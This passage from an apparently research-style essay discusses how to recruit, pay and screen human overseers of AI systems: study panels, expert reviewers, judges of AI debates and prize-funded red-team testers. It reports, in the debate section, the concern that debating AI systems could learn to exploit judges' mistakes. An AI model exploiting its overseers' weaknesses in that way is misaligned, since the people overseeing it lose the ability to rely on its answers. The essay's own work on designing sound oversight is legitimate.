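The second draw changes some people's terms, so everyone needs a supplement to ensure that nobody loses by it. In this example, $6 an hour is enough, which comes to $6,300 for 350 people who work three hours each.

Participants can know that they are in a study of pay without knowing the details. The consent form could state that the terms may change once, that pay will never fall below what the advertisement promised, and that anyone may leave and keep what they have earned. The organiser would explain the rest afterwards. People who expect a change will give less weight to the advertised terms, so the experiment may underestimate the recruitment effect. That bias is probably worth accepting for an organiser who wants to keep working with the same people.

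Many panel members will not come back: only 39 percent of the 3,187 people who took Beck and colleagues' survey on attitudes to AI returned a week later for the annotation task. At that rate, an organiser who needs 350 people has to invite about 900. People who drop out before the second draw affect only whom the results apply to. People who quit after learning their terms are a bigger problem because they can make the groups different again. An equal payment to everyone who finishes would reduce this. The organiser should also count how many people leave each group and score whatever they completed.

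### Expert reviewers

"Expert oversight" can mean several jobs that call for different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a way to document human oversight, gives the example of an AI system that evaluates job applicants. A hiring manager decides whether to rely on the system in each case, a technician monitors its overall performance, and compliance officers look into reported unfairness. The proposed documentation covers who these people are, what they are trained to do and what they are responsible for. An organiser could add how they were chosen and paid, so that readers of the results can tell recruitment effects from incentive effects.

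A reviewer's pay should depend partly on errors that the organiser has planted, and the balance between bonus and penalty needs care. In the video project, reviewers earned a bonus for fixing an annotator's mistake, received base pay if they found nothing and paid a penalty if they were wrong. A reviewer who wants to earn as much as possible will report an error when its probability exceeds

penalty / (bonus + penalty)

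A reviewer who earns $1 for flagging a real error and loses $1 for a false alarm stays silent unless an error is more likely than not. Cutting the penalty to 25 cents lowers that threshold to a 20 percent chance of error. The penalty should be much smaller than the bonus where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, as in medical advice.

The usual objection to high pay for experts is that it attracts people with fake credentials. Suppose a test passes 80 percent of real experts and 10 percent of impostors. If one applicant in ten is an impostor, impostors make up about 1 percent of the people who pass. If higher pay raises their share of applicants to 40 percent, they make up about 8 percent of those who pass. And if AI systems help impostors pass as often as real experts do, their share stays at 40 percent after the test.

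Cutting the rate would drive away real experts as well as unqualified applicants. A supervised test, followed by probation at an ordinary rate, would work better. Someone who expects to be caught after ten hours would earn $300 at $30 an hour, compared with $1,500 at $150. Recruiters can still advertise $150 an hour for those who complete probation, which will appeal most to people who expect to pass.

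### Judges of AI debates

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) made the original case for studying the people who judge AI systems. It focused on debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers, a person decides which gave more true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a person can recognise the better argument even on questions they could not have answered alone.

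Irving and Askell thought that debate might amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. If the judge were good enough, honest arguments would win and correct the judge's mistakes, but otherwise the systems would learn to exploit those mistakes. They described the existence of this threshold as an intuition and warned that it could differ widely between questions. If it exists, small improvements in judges could matter a great deal near it and very little elsewhere.

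Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges", modelled on superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Superforecasters improved with practice and did even better in teams, and a brief training course still helped forecasters in general one or two years later. If judging is similar, both selection and training should work. But Irving and Askell warned that any test for good judges might bias who is chosen. They also did not know whether people who judge well in one subject would judge well in another. This matters because a test needs questions with known answers, and the pool may have to judge questions without them. None of their seven research questions was about how to pay judges.

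#### What later experiments found

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a financial incentive with 192 people from Prolific. Participants questioned an AI model about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, then chose between two answers to each question. A random half knew they could win £6. The incentive made no detectable difference, but the prize was a poor incentive. To win, a participant had to question the model so well that an AI system imitating their approach would score at least 10 points higher on 72 other questions, and nobody managed this.

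Recruiting for general ability did not look promising either. Participants' numeracy accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in their accuracy (r = 0.25). As a group they were right 71 percent of the time, but they would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted all of the model's answers. In a second study, people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. If everyone in a pool does this, adding more judges will not remove the error they share.

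In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied 369 paid judges and found that rhetorical techniques, applied to both right and wrong answers, shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. This happened even though every judge could earn a small bonus of 50 cents for the correct verdict.

The format of the task may matter more than pay or selection. Rahman and colleagues compared debates between two AI advisers with sessions where a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 70.1 percent of the time after a debate and 60.0 percent after hearing one adviser. After a single adviser, judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 scored 56 percent and sceptics scored 64 percent. After debates, the mainstream judges scored 71 percent and the sceptics 69 percent.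 An organiser who had tested candidates with one adviser would have concluded that sceptics made better judges, although the two groups scored almost the same after debates. A screening test should therefore use the same format as the real work.

Debate doesn't always help. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, seeing AI arguments on both sides did not improve raters' fact-checking compared with working unaided. But those raters could search the web, the model had no training in arguing both sides, and the arguments were long enough that people may have ignored them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges gained from debate. In the same study, adding a varied set of AI judges to a group's discussion did not make the people significantly more accurate than discussing the question only with each other, so AI judges are not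 yet a proven substitute for recruiting people with different blind spots.

### Prize-funded testers

In some pools, testers look for ways to make a model behave badly. Averaging is irrelevant here because only one person needs to find a flaw. If ten testers each have an independent 10 percent chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 65 percent. But if none of them can find half of the flaws, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of finding any of the others, the group will find only 45 percent of the flaws on average, even though the average tester is just as good. Different backgrounds and methods are therefore at least as valuable among these testers as on a panel of judges.

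Overseers should have a realistic chance of winning the prize. Beck and colleagues' bonus went only to the top 10 percent, and nobody won Recchia and colleagues' prize, so neither study shows that money fails to motivate overseers. A single large prize may attract strong entrants, but it gives everyone else a reason to give up once they think someone is ahead. Paying testers for every new flaw they find avoids this problem. Paying a modest fee for well-documented failed attempts would also keep cautious people in the pool and give the developer a record of what testers have already tried.

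Testers can abuse both payments by reporting one flaw in ten versions or padding their records of failed attempts. The organiser can pay only once for all reports with the same underlying cause, limit the number of paid attempts and check a random sample of them.

### Volunteer panels

Volunteers cost little and may care about the work, but people with free time and a strong interest in AI are unlikely to represent everyone a system will serve. Weighting can correct part of this. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of the population but only 5 of 100 volunteers. Giving each of the five a weight of 4, and reducing the weights of the others to match, restores the balance. The panel's average is then only as precise as that of about 68 equally weighted people, and five volunteers still represent a fifth of the population. If those five joined because their views are unusual for their group,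 weighting makes the result worse.

Recruiting more people from the missing group is a more reliable solution, and it may require paying them. A flat fee that covers people's time and costs, such as childcare, would let more of them take part without rewarding any particular opinion. The fee could also discourage some existing volunteers or make them less careful. The organiser can check by offering it to a random half of new invitees, then comparing who joins and how well they answer factual questions with known answers.

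Attitudes to AI deserve the same attention as age or nationality, since sceptics did better in Beck and colleagues' emissions task. More than half of the participants in that task were recruited directly from Prolific, without taking the earlier survey, and their accuracy was similar to that of the people most favourable to AI. An organiser who recruits in the ordinary way may therefore get a pool that trusts AI systems more than is ideal for overseeing them. Admitting only sceptics would go too far, since they also rejected more correct suggestions. A short survey before recruitment would let the organiser include both sceptics and people favourable to AI.

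On questions of value, such as how an AI system should discuss religion, the organiser should record how the panel split, not just the majority's answer.
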